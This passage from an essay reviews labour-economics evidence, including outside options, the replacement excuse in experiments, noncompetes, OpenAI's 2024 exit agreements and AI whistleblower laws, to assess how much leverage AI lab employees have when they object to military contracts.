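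The index would probably miss the earlier stages too. The German records contain workers' age, sex, education and training, but not their moral views. Suppose one engineer in ten objects, and all the objectors have moved to the last acceptable employer while the other engineers remain evenly spread across employers. The index for engineers as a whole would be −0.014, which is close to 0. To measure convergence, economists would have to ask people which jobs they would refuse and count only the jobs they would accept.

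### When a worker hears of another job

People often hear about jobs from former co-workers. In *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, Caldwell and Harmon (2019) used this to study what happens when someone's alternatives improve but her work stays the same. They had monthly records of employees at Danish companies from 2008 to 2016, and counted the new positions at firms where each person's former colleagues now worked. Two people who do the same job at the same firm can have different former colleagues, so one may hear of openings that the other doesn't.

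Ten extra positions made a person 15% more likely to change employers that month. Only about 1% of workers did so in a normal month, so few additional people moved. Average earnings rose by only about $50 a year because most people's pay didn't change. If the whole gain had gone to full-time workers who used the news to renegotiate, their base pay would have risen by 11%, though Caldwell and Harmon think this is probably too high.

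Only the largest 10% of improvements in workers' outside options led them to leave, but the largest 30% raised their pay. This is what we would expect if employers give raises to people who could credibly leave, so counting resignations will understate how much influence the possibility of leaving gives people.

Openings in other parts of Denmark drew some people away but didn't raise the pay of those who stayed. Caldwell and Harmon suggest that employers doubted their workers would relocate, even though the country's two largest cities are only three hours apart by car. An alternative that some people take can therefore still be useless in a negotiation. Managers at an AI lab might likewise doubt that an engineer would leave for a university job at a third of her salary, and engineers who would go may struggle to convince them.

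News of other jobs raised professionals' pay twice as much as technicians' and nearly five times as much as that of the least skilled group. *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, a study of people who hold two jobs at once, found a similar divide. When the second job began to pay more, people in the top quarter of earners got a raise in their main job and were no more likely to leave it, while those in the bottom quarter got no significant raise and were more likely to quit. AI researchers are highly paid, so their employers probably bargain with them over pay.

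Some people don't use the outside options they have. In *Outside Job Opportunities and the Gender Gap in Pay*, Fredriksson, Gülümser and Hensvik (2025) found that men and women responded very similarly to outside opportunities in changing jobs, and attributed the difference in pay to how they negotiate. An objector may likewise have a good offer and never mention it to her manager.

Having even one rival employer can make workers much more responsive to pay. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026), in *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, studied Uber drivers, some of whom could also drive for one competing platform. Uber randomly varied drivers' pay, which showed how strongly their hours on the app responded to it. Access to the competitor nearly doubled that response. By the standard formula, a profit-maximising company would keep 68% of what the drivers' work brought in if they had no competitor to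 drive for, and about 50% if they had one.

The result supports the idea that one lab without a military contract could give objectors elsewhere some leverage. But a researcher can't switch labs as easily as an Uber driver switches apps between passengers, because the researcher has to apply for a job and the other lab may have no vacancy. Even with a second platform, the company could hold back half of what drivers brought in. Having few employers lowers pay by less across the wider US labour market. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2022), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, found that moving from median employer concentration to the 95th percentile reduced wages by 2.6% on average.

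### Unemployment as an alternative

Once every lab has signed, an objector may have to leave the field to avoid the work, perhaps without another job. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, tested whether higher income in unemployment gives employed people more bargaining power. Austria raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, by as much as 28% in the 1985 reform. Austrians who quit can claim benefits after 28 days, so the reforms also improved the position of eligible workers who were thinking of resigning. Jäger and colleagues compared wage growth between workers who stood to get higher benefits and those who didn't.

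A widely used bargaining model predicts that higher unemployment benefits raise wages substantially. It treats a worker's wage as a weighted average of what her job produces and what she could get by leaving. Earlier research on how firms share their gains with staff suggests a weight of about 10% on the first and 90% on the second. If a worker who leaves expects to spend a tenth of her time on benefits and the rest in a new job, an extra dollar of benefit adds 10 cents to the value of leaving and 9 cents to her wage. Her next employer would also have to pay her more, which raises the value of leaving further and brings the total increase in her wage to about 48 cents. Allowing for people who don't claim benefits, or whose benefits run out, lowers the prediction to 24 cents.

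Wages rose by less than one cent for each extra dollar of benefit, and the preferred estimate rules out anything above three cents. Even low-paid workers and those at high risk of unemployment saw no meaningful gain. Neither did people just hired out of unemployment, although their pay was newly set.

Jäger and colleagues suggest that employees bargain by pointing to other job offers or by holding out longer, rather than by threatening to become unemployed. This fits the outside-option principle, because very few people would give up a job to live on benefits, even if benefits were somewhat higher. By the same reasoning, a charity that offered a stipend to anyone who resigned from a lab on principle would give leverage only to people already close to leaving.

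The Austrian evidence doesn't apply to someone who would rather be unemployed than stay, such as Turner when he left Google DeepMind. Such people are too rare in an ordinary workforce to affect average wages. They may be more common at an AI lab, where some staff have savings and strong moral views. Leaving AI also needn't mean unemployment, since many researchers could find other technical work. The Danish results show that offers from other employers sometimes raise pay.

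### What workers believe about their alternatives

People decide whether to leave a job based on what they think they would find elsewhere, and they may be wrong. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) asked German employees to imagine that they had to leave their jobs and had three months to find another in the same occupation. They asked whether the new job would pay more, the same or less, and by how much. The researchers then looked up what had happened to people who had left the same firms and found new jobs after a spell of unemployment. They chose people who had been unemployed because most of them had probably not left by choice.

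Employees at a firm whose leavers typically gained 10% in pay expected to earn only about 1% more by leaving than employees at a firm whose leavers gained nothing. Around 40% of all respondents expected exactly the same pay elsewhere as they earned now. Jäger and colleagues call this anchoring, because people seem to judge what other employers would pay by what they already earn. The main comparison covers only 206 people. A second comparison used a statistical model to predict what each of 419 respondents would earn after a forced move, and the result was nearly the same.

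Anchoring makes employees of low-paying firms too pessimistic about their outside options. Workers at a firm that paid worse than about three-quarters of others underestimated what they could earn elsewhere by around 10 percentage points. Jäger and colleagues also told some people in an online experiment the average wage of similar workers. When this information raised people's estimates of their outside pay by 10 percentage points, they became 2.6 percentage points more likely to say they would quit. The experiment recorded only their intentions, within minutes of their reading the information.

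Employees at firms that pay unusually well make the opposite error and underestimate how much they would lose by leaving. If the same is true at AI labs, some staff may think they can afford to leave when they can't. That could strengthen their position for a while, because a researcher who wrongly believes she would be better off elsewhere will still go, and managers who know what she believes have to take her seriously. But lab researchers often hear from recruiters and may know the market much better than the Germans in the survey.

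The survey didn't ask about employers' policies, but people might judge those in the same way. An engineer whose lab has a military contract may assume that every other lab has one too and never look for an exception. A well-publicised refusal like Anthropic's would correct that mistake. Another engineer may be planning to move to a rival in the mistaken belief that it has no such contract, and news that it had signed one might persuade them to stay.

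### Outside options and the willingness to complain

Few studies look at anything other than pay, but some cover working conditions. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) examined whether American workers are less willing to report harassment when losing their jobs would be harder on them. In anonymous surveys, at least one worker in 28 reports experiencing sexual harassment at work each year, but only one in 11,000 files a formal charge with the responsible federal agency. In 2015, 72% of the charges also involved retaliation by the employer.

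The agency's files don't include unreported cases, so Dahl and Knepper looked at how strong the reported ones were. If fear of dismissal first silences people with weaker or less serious cases, the agency should find merit in a larger share of the remaining charges when jobs are scarce. Each percentage point increase in the unemployment rate did raise the chance that a charge had merit, by 0.5% to 0.7%.

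North Carolina provided a sharper test in 2013, when it cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and shortened how long people could claim it. The share of harassment charges with merit then rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30% relative to other states. The method assumes that harassment didn't become more severe when workers' alternatives got worse. That is open to question, because harassers may behave worse when they notice that their victims can't afford to leave.

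Unemployment benefits thus seem to affect whether people complain, although they had almost no effect on wages in Austria. Both can be true because higher benefits don't convince an employer that an employee asking for a raise might leave, but they can make complaining safer by giving her more to live on if she is fired.

Some of the research that Dahl and Knepper cite measures working conditions directly. Johnson and colleagues found that serious workplace injuries fell by 12% in states that passed laws to protect whistleblowers in the 1970s and 1980s. Grittner and Johnson found that an immigration enforcement programme made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor conditions, and that injury rates then rose. Employers seem to run safer workplaces when staff can complain without fear. But harassment and unsafe conditions are often illegal, so a complaint can bring in a regulator,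 while someone who objects to a lawful military contract usually has no regulator to turn to. None of these studies measures whether an employer changed what it made or whom it sold to.

The research on complaints suggests that rivals with the same policies can still help an objector. She couldn't avoid military work by moving to a lab that has also signed a military contract, but that lab could still employ her if her present one fired her for protesting. As long as rival labs are willing to hire known protesters, she can speak up with less risk to her livelihood even after all of them have signed, though her managers may still ignore her.

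## Experiments and surveys on refusing objectionable work

A researcher who could afford to refuse military work may still decide that refusing is pointless. If she won't do it, a colleague will, and if her whole lab withdraws, the Pentagon can buy from another. Economists call this reasoning the replacement excuse, or the replacement logic. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives several examples. When members of the British Parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would happily supply the arms. Andrew Fastow, who helped the energy company Enron hide its losses, said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this didn't excuse him.

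The replacement excuse becomes more plausible when rival labs sign the same contract, because it is closer to being true. In the earlier example of a lab with 20 objectors, three left even after the rival had signed, because their moral cost of 6 equalled their pay. If they came to believe that refusing changed nothing, and this cut their moral cost to 4, staying would be worth 2 to them. That is more than the 1 they could get outside the field, so the lab could sign without losing anyone.

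### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, had people choose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. About 46% of those who decided alone took the money. When buyers and sellers bargained in a market where every sale killed a mouse, 76% were willing to trade. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, but they had compared a single decision made alone with repeated decisions in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the gap, but it disappeared when people made both kinds of decision repeatedly. They concluded that repetition, rather than the market, had worn down people's scruples.

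Someone who refused to trade in these markets could usually prevent a sale, so the replacement excuse rarely applied. Falk, Neuber and Szech tested the excuse more directly with 252 people, mostly students in Bonn. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without communicating. Each could take or refuse €10, and if anyone in a group took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. At least one person in every group took it, so all the groups' mice died.

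The result follows from comparing two payoffs. Let c be how bad a person would feel about the deaths, in units of €10, and let p be the chance that all seven others refuse. If she takes the money, the mice certainly die and she gets 1 − c. If she refuses, they die only if someone else takes it, so she expects −(1 − p)c. She does better by taking the money when c is less than 1/p.

Someone with a c of 3 would refuse the money if she were deciding alone, because p would be 1. In a group where she thought p was 1/4, she would take it, because 3 is less than 1/p, which is 4. Her taking the money makes the others less likely to be decisive, which gives them more reason to take it too. People who thought they were unlikely to be decisive did take the money much more often.

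Falk and colleagues estimated that 13.6% of participants would refuse the money whatever the odds of saving the mice. Of those who thought they had no chance of saving them, 17.9% still turned it down. When all the labs have signed, such people are the objectors least affected by the excuse that they would be replaced. The participants were students giving up €10, so these percentages are weak evidence of how many AI researchers would give up a career.

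### After the first person gives in

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a children's cancer charity. People deciding alone chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation. In groups of eight, €120 would go to the charity only if nobody took the money. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. In a surprise second round, the proportion barely changed among people deciding alone but rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, after members had learned that someone had destroyed the donation in the first round.

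In a third version, 240 people decided one after another, knowing what the earlier members of their group had chosen. About 32% of those who decided while the donation was still intact took the money, compared with about 95% of those who decided after someone had destroyed it. Only two of the 30 groups saved their donation.

AI labs also decide on military contracts partly in sequence, and one willing supplier may be enough for the military to get what it wants. A researcher whose lab is the first to consider signing can still hope that refusal will stop the work, but a researcher at the eighth lab to sign has little reason to. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment's outcome was all or nothing, whereas one lab's refusal might delay a military project or leave it with a worse model.

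People in the experiment greatly overestimated their chances of being decisive. Given the refusal rate in the simultaneous charity groups, the chance that seven others would all refuse was only about 0.2%. Many people therefore refused partly because they were too hopeful. The Pentagon may have removed the same kind of hope among lab employees when it published a list of eight suppliers.

### When one supplier can serve everyone

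In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) ran a market experiment that varied how much each person could trade. Trades earned participants money but cancelled donations to UNICEF for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, so that anyone who held back reduced the harm, 16% of participants tried to make trades that brought them tiny gains and did comparatively large harm. When any trader could serve the entire market, so that holding back achieved nothing, 83% did.

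A few unscrupulous traders could have caused most of the harm in the second market by trading a great deal. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with similar, middling moral views, and the outcome was just as bad. In another test, they showed some participants information selected from earlier sessions to make them believe that more of the others were trading. Those participants then traded more, which is good evidence that believing others are trading causes people to trade more.

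The market for AI models is probably closer to the second kind. A lab can copy a model at little cost, so a single lab with enough computing power could meet much of the military's demand.

### Whether a social norm helps

People may be less willing to use the replacement excuse for something that almost everyone condemns. In a 2015 talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling reported a large experiment in which the excuse had no effect when a clear norm ruled out the selfish action. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper he wrote with Özdemir, reported the same pattern. Where no norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise do so. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) wrote only that their data were consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

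The vaccine experiment gives further reason for caution. Of 1,022 participants, 841 said it was socially inappropriate to keep €1 rather than donate €1.50 to UNICEF. Participants' disapproval of trading was about the same in all the markets, yet they traded far more when they thought others would do it anyway. The norm may be too weak to stop people even when four-fifths of them accept it, or it may be easier to ignore in a busy market than in a simple choice.

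If norms help, they should help most with work that researchers widely condemn, such as building autonomous weapons. They would be less useful against an "any lawful use" contract, which covers both office paperwork and targeting. Researchers disagree about many of the uses such a contract allows, so someone working on a general-purpose model under one can more easily tell herself that another lab would supply it.

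### Jobs that someone else will fill

In the experiments so far, people accepted or refused a payment, but quitting is a decision about a job. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (2024), Schneider, Brun and Weber set up two small labour markets in which students in Zurich named the wage they would need to do a task.

The researchers first identified the less scrupulous participants with a game in which people could earn more by lying, at the expense of another person and a charity. In the first study, 66 of the 240 participants lied for gain. Some participants then competed for neutral work, and others for jobs that involved giving dishonest advice likely to reduce a UNICEF donation for malaria treatment. The two groups behaved alike in the neutral market, but those who had lied for gain offered to do the dishonest work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. The dishonest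 work paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round than the neutral work, which paid roughly 3 francs.

In the first study, participants could hope that refusing a harmful job would leave it undone. In the second study, which had 354 participants, computer-simulated workers took any harmful jobs the students refused, so the same number got done regardless. Those jobs involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Students who took them could also pay a little to reduce the harm, which gave anyone who cared only about the outcome a reason to apply.

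The more scrupulous students still offered to do the work only 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the others, and were about 21 percentage points less likely to get it. One participant left the experiment and gave up substantial earnings, despite knowing that this wouldn't change the donations. The study is the best evidence here that some people will refuse a job even when a replacement is certain. But most of the scrupulous students did offer to work, and those who refused gave up only a few francs and could do neutral work instead, while an objector whose only alternative is to leave AI would have to give up far more.

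Arguments for or against objectionable work may not change many people's willingness to do it. In *How malleable is the aversion to stigmatized work?* (2025), Schneider, Schonger and Schurtenberger found that people wanted substantially more pay to help market tobacco than to do similar work without the stigma. Neither the tobacco industry's arguments nor its critics' affected their behaviour. If lab employees are similar, a raise may do more than a speech about national security to keep someone who objects to the work.

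### Higher pay for objectionable work

Outside the laboratory, the three researchers compared Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016 with people's ratings of how immoral different industries were. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. They controlled for factors such as workers' experience and managerial duties, but tobacco wholesalers and lenders may pay well for other reasons. The laboratory markets are better evidence that moral objections can raise pay, although the amounts of money were tiny.

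A wage premium makes objectionable work more expensive, so it could restrain an employer even if nobody protests. Nearly three-quarters of participants in the first study were in the more scrupulous group, so their reluctance could raise the wage. At an AI lab, the employees who object to a military contract may be too few to raise it.

Once every lab has signed the contract, none has to pay more than its rivals to make up for it. The only premium left would be the gap between pay in AI and pay in other fields. AI researchers already earn much more than they would elsewhere, so many labs may be able to keep their objectors without paying extra.

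### A staff that objects less

When objectors resign, the makeup of a lab's staff also changes. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers oppose military work, and half of them resign over a contract. The lab replaces them with 15 people who knew about the contract when they applied, only two of whom object to it. The lab now has 17 objectors instead of 30. A petition against the next contract will probably attract fewer signatures, even if that contract is worse.

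Resignations can also remove people who would have limited the harm. In the second Swiss study, workers did either harmful jobs or a beneficial version of them, and could pay 0.2 francs to improve the result. Across both kinds of work, the more scrupulous workers paid 40% of the time and the others 16%. But people doing the harmful jobs paid more often than people doing the beneficial ones, which Schneider and colleagues had not expected. Higher wages may partly explain the difference. A lab whose strongest objectors have left may therefore still employ people willing to make some effort to limit harm, though probably fewer.

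When rival labs adopt the same policy, this sorting slows. Objectors who would have moved to a rival stay, so their labs keep more internal critics. A lab that refuses the policy, as Anthropic has refused "any lawful use" terms, may attract objectors from elsewhere. If it later changed its position, it could face stronger opposition from its staff than any of the labs that signed earlier.

### What AI researchers said they would do

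*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 completed at least part of the survey. Respondents gave their views on colleagues working on particular military uses of AI. Those opposed then said what they would do if their own organisation took on the work.

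Asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Among those who opposed such work, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and 75% said they would avoid working on the weapons. Less than 1% of opponents said they would do nothing.

Opinion depended heavily on how the AI would be used. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% military logistics. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2020 survey of American AI professionals by Aiken, Kagan and Page, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also found more opposition to battlefield uses than to others. The 31% is therefore probably too high for a general military contract, particularly if employees can't find out whether the military uses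 their model for weapons.

Far fewer people have resigned publicly than the survey might suggest. Of the Google employees who objected to the Pentagon deal, only a few have said they quit over it. Others may have left without giving a reason or privately threatened to resign. The survey counted threats together with resignations, so someone who threatened to leave and then stayed would still have acted consistently with their survey answer.

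The people surveyed also differ from today's lab employees. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and they answered when labs were less important to the field and paid less. A professor who says she would resign if her university built autonomous weapons may never expect to face that decision. She also loses nothing by saying so, whereas a Google researcher who quits may give up a large salary.

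Refusing to join the project is probably the easiest of the responses in the survey to carry out, because it lets an objector keep her job. A lab can accommodate many refusals by moving objectors to other projects, as long as enough of their colleagues are willing to do the work.

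## Noncompetes, exit agreements and security clearances

An engineer who gets an offer from a lab without a military contract may still be unable to start work there. Many employers have staff sign a *noncompete*, a contract term that bars them from joining or founding a rival for a set time after they leave. Until that time runs out, the offer is no more useful to the engineer than one from a lab that has signed the same military contract.

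In the earlier example of a lab with 20 objectors, the 17 milder ones each got 3 by staying and 5 by moving to a rival that refused military work. If a noncompete lowers the value of moving by more than 2, perhaps because it means months without pay, all 17 stay. The three stronger objectors still leave, but the lab loses only 12 from their departure, so it signs the contract worth 50.

Noncompetes also reduce what a lab gains by refusing military work. In the example with two labs, the holdout gained g by hiring the other lab's objectors. If those objectors can't start for a year, g is smaller and both labs are more likely to sign.

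### Michigan's accident

It is hard to measure the effect of noncompetes by comparing places that enforce them with places that don't, such as California, because people may move there for the jobs or the weather. An accidental change to Michigan's law provided a better test. A 1905 statute had made noncompetes void, and in March 1985 the legislature repealed it as part of a general reform of antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of noncompetes as a reason for the bill in more than 20 pages of legislative analysis. Two Michigan lawyers told them that nobody had lobbied for the change or expected it. Lawyers soon noticed and wrote articles telling the profession that employers could now enforce noncompetes. Two years later, the legislature limited noncompetes to reasonable terms but did not restore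 the ban.

The researchers followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the repeal, either in Michigan or in one of ten other states that didn't enforce noncompetes. A patent usually names the inventor's employer, so they counted a move when someone's next patent named a different employer. They compared the change in how often inventors changed employers in Michigan with the change in the other states.

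Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, summarise the result as an 8.1% fall in the mobility of Michigan inventors relative to the others. The 2008 draft put the fall at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Patent data also leave out people who never patent, and they don't show whether someone resigned or lost their job.

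The law held specialists back more than generalists. A programmer with widely useful skills can take a job in an unrelated industry, but someone who knows only speech recognition will mostly get offers from competitors. Researchers who train very large AI models are probably more like specialists, since few companies outside the labs do that work.

Some Michigan employers later lost their enthusiasm for noncompetes. Louis Rabaut, one of the two lawyers, said they had liked keeping their staff but then realized they couldn't hire from rivals.

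### Hawaii's ban for technology workers

From 1 July 2015, Hawaii banned noncompetes in new contracts at technology businesses, but not in other industries. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared Hawaii's technology workers both with other workers in Hawaii and with technology workers in other states. Together, these comparisons could rule out a general boom in Hawaii or in technology as the cause of any changes after the ban.

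After the ban, the share of technology workers who left their employers each quarter rose by about 11%, or roughly one percentage point, from an average of around 9%. New hires' pay rose by 4.2% and average pay by only 0.7%, which makes sense because people already in their jobs kept their old contracts. The gain for new hires was 5.5% in the first year and 1.7% over the next nine months, after which the data end. The same law also banned nonsolicitation clauses, which may account for part of the effect.

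Balasubramanian and colleagues also followed careers for longer, using records from 30 states. Eight years after starting a job, technology workers in a state with average noncompete enforcement had held 8% fewer jobs than similar workers in a state with none, and had earned 4.6% less in total.

These averages include many people who never signed a noncompete, so they understate its effect on those who did. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill and Freiberg measured that effect more directly by randomly varying the terms of about 14,000 job offers from two finance firms to freelance recruiters. Removing the noncompete increased moves between competing employers by 30% to 57% and raised what workers earned from the two firms by 12% to 16%. The contracts were short and the workers freelance, so these percentages may not apply to an AI lab. Cowgill and Freiberg also found no sign that removing noncompetes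 led workers to leak information, the danger employers usually cite to justify them.

### Clauses that no court would enforce

A noncompete can keep people in their jobs even if the employer could never win in court. Marx and Fleming describe interviews with 52 patent holders in speech recognition, in which a quarter of those who had signed a noncompete and then changed jobs left the industry. They reported lower pay, fading skills and lost contacts, though none of their former employers had sued them.

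*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) surveyed 11,500 people and found that those with noncompetes changed jobs less often and were less likely to go to a competitor, even in states that don't enforce them. This is a correlation, and employers may use noncompetes with people who were likely to stay anyway.

Mistaken beliefs about the law probably explain part of why noncompetes discourage people from changing jobs. About 70% of employees in states that don't enforce noncompetes wrongly believe the clauses are enforceable, close to the 75% who correctly believe this in states that do, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell. The underlying study, *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024), concludes that this mistake probably leads people to pass up better jobs. When Prescott and Starr told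 employees what the law was, many changed their minds about it, but the clause still seemed to affect whether they would take a new job. Workers may reasonably want to avoid a lawsuit even if they would win it.

Employees often learn about a noncompete too late to bargain over it. In a survey of 1,029 engineers cited by Marx and Fleming, nearly 70% of those asked to sign a noncompete were asked after they had accepted the job, and so after they had turned down other offers. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) found in *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* that only 10% of employees across the US workforce negotiate over their noncompetes.

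A rich employee can wait out a noncompete. When Vic Gundotra left Microsoft for Google in 2006, he had a one-year noncompete and spent the year on philanthropy. Senior AI researchers could often afford to do the same, though they would lose a year's salary and fall behind in a fast-moving field.

### American law

California has refused to enforce noncompetes since the nineteenth century, and OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI staff are based there. Since January 2024 its law has also voided noncompetes regardless of where or when the employee signed them. The law makes an exception for owners who sell a business, so a noncompete could still bind the founder of a start-up that a lab buys. Labs can also sue employees who take trade secrets when they leave, so an engineer who changes labs has to be careful about what she copies and uses.

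The rest of the United States has no single rule. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on nearly all noncompetes. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and said it would pursue individual employers instead. States still set their own rules, and in 2025 Florida began to allow noncompetes of up to four years for many highly paid employees.

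### Google DeepMind and British law

English courts enforce a noncompete only if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its legitimate business interests. About five million workers have one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government Working Paper Options to Reform Noncompete Clauses in Employment Contracts* (2025).

Google DeepMind, based in London, reportedly keeps some departing employees out of the industry for up to a year. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) described noncompete clauses aimed especially at people working on key projects such as the Gemini models, and a full year of paid leave for some senior researchers. Google defended the terms as standard.

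Britons call this kind of paid absence *garden leave*, because the employee draws a salary and stays at home. It can weaken a researcher's threat to quit, because although she loses no pay at first, she falls behind in her field, and the new lab may not want to wait a year for her. It can also strengthen the threat, because her old lab pays a full salary for no work, which makes her departure cost more than an ordinary resignation. Google presumably thinks keeping her knowledge from a competitor is worth the money. If she objects to the AI race itself and plans to leave the field anyway, the delay doesn't matter to her and she still gets a year's pay.

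In May 2023, British ministers announced a three-month limit on noncompetes but did not act on it, as DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts* recounts. A new working paper in November 2025 included options to limit the length of noncompetes, ban them completely or ban them below a certain salary, according to Withers' *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* (2026). A ban below a certain salary would probably not cover AI researchers.

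*Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law* (James, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on noncompetes and said some companies had gone "too far" with such restrictions. AI start-ups had helped bring this about. A month earlier, according to the Ukrainian article *Britain Plans to Scrap the Noncompete Rules That Angered AI Start-ups* (Syzov, 2026), Inherent Labs, whose founders came from Google DeepMind, had published an open letter from 20 founders against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Former employees had thus kept pressing, after they left, for a change that would help their former colleagues.

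It is unclear how much the law will change. Finance and consulting groups asked Burnham to reform noncompetes rather than abolish them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects employers to use garden leave more if they lose noncompetes. The government has said it will also look at long notice periods, but its autumn Budget gave employers little clarity about the plans, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. For now, a DeepMind researcher in London who wants to join Anthropic may have to wait months longer than a Google colleague in California would.

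### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI couldn't stop its staff from joining rivals, but until May 2024 it could put strong pressure on them to stay quiet after they left. On 17 May, in the week that two leaders of its safety research resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

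Equity made up much of an OpenAI employee's pay, so refusing to sign could cost them a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who declined to sign, said he had expected to give up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

An employee could leave OpenAI, sign the exit agreement, keep her equity and join a competitor the next day. She would lose money only if she left without giving up her freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI therefore still lost her labour when she resigned, but colleagues, customers and legislators learned very little from her resignation. Outsiders couldn't even tell that she had to stay silent to keep the money, and could easily have mistaken her silence for contentment.

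OpenAI backed down within a week. The day after the story appeared, Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Piper then published corporate documents he had signed that gave the company the power to take back vested equity. By 23 May, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and that it released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

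OpenAI reversed course quickly, while protests over military contracts have gone on for years. OpenAI had little to lose by dropping the terms, since it said it had never used them. Every employee with equity also had a personal reason to object, whatever they thought about safety, and so did anyone considering a job offer. By contrast, dropping a military contract costs a company revenue and may anger the government, and many employees don't mind the work.

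In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about other terms in OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the company had made employees give up their right to rewards for reporting wrongdoing and had required them to get its consent before passing information to federal authorities. In many circumstances, employers can still offer severance pay in return for a promise of silence. OpenAI's retreat didn't end disputes over such terms at other labs, and DeepMind researchers were contesting lifelong bans on criticism in late 2026.

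### Whistleblower laws

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that these protections were too narrow for AI, because no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them.

California partly filled the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most capable models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel.

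The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a danger may not be protected. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The new law therefore offers almost nothing to an employee who objects to "any lawful use" terms because of what the military might lawfully do, though it could greatly help one who thinks her lab is hiding a dangerous test result.

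In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and would protect reports of substantial dangers to public safety or national security even if nobody had broken a law. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. In November 2025, the European Union office that oversees the most capable models opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the bloc's AI Act.

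All of these measures cover reports to authorities or managers. They give little protection to someone who publishes a resignation letter or talks to a journalist, so they help a regulator learn about a danger more than they help an objector rally the public.

### What a security clearance does to a threat to quit

Staff who work with the military's classified networks may need a *security clearance*, a government's permission to see classified information. In the United States, a person can't apply for one on her own, so a government agency or a company with classified work has to sponsor her for a job that requires it. She fills out a questionnaire about her finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, investigators check her answers, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance. Applicants normally have to be US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

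Security clearances give engineers some leverage. If a lab has few cleared engineers and needs months to clear another, it can't quickly replace one who quits. An uncleared colleague with the same technical skills would be much easier to replace.

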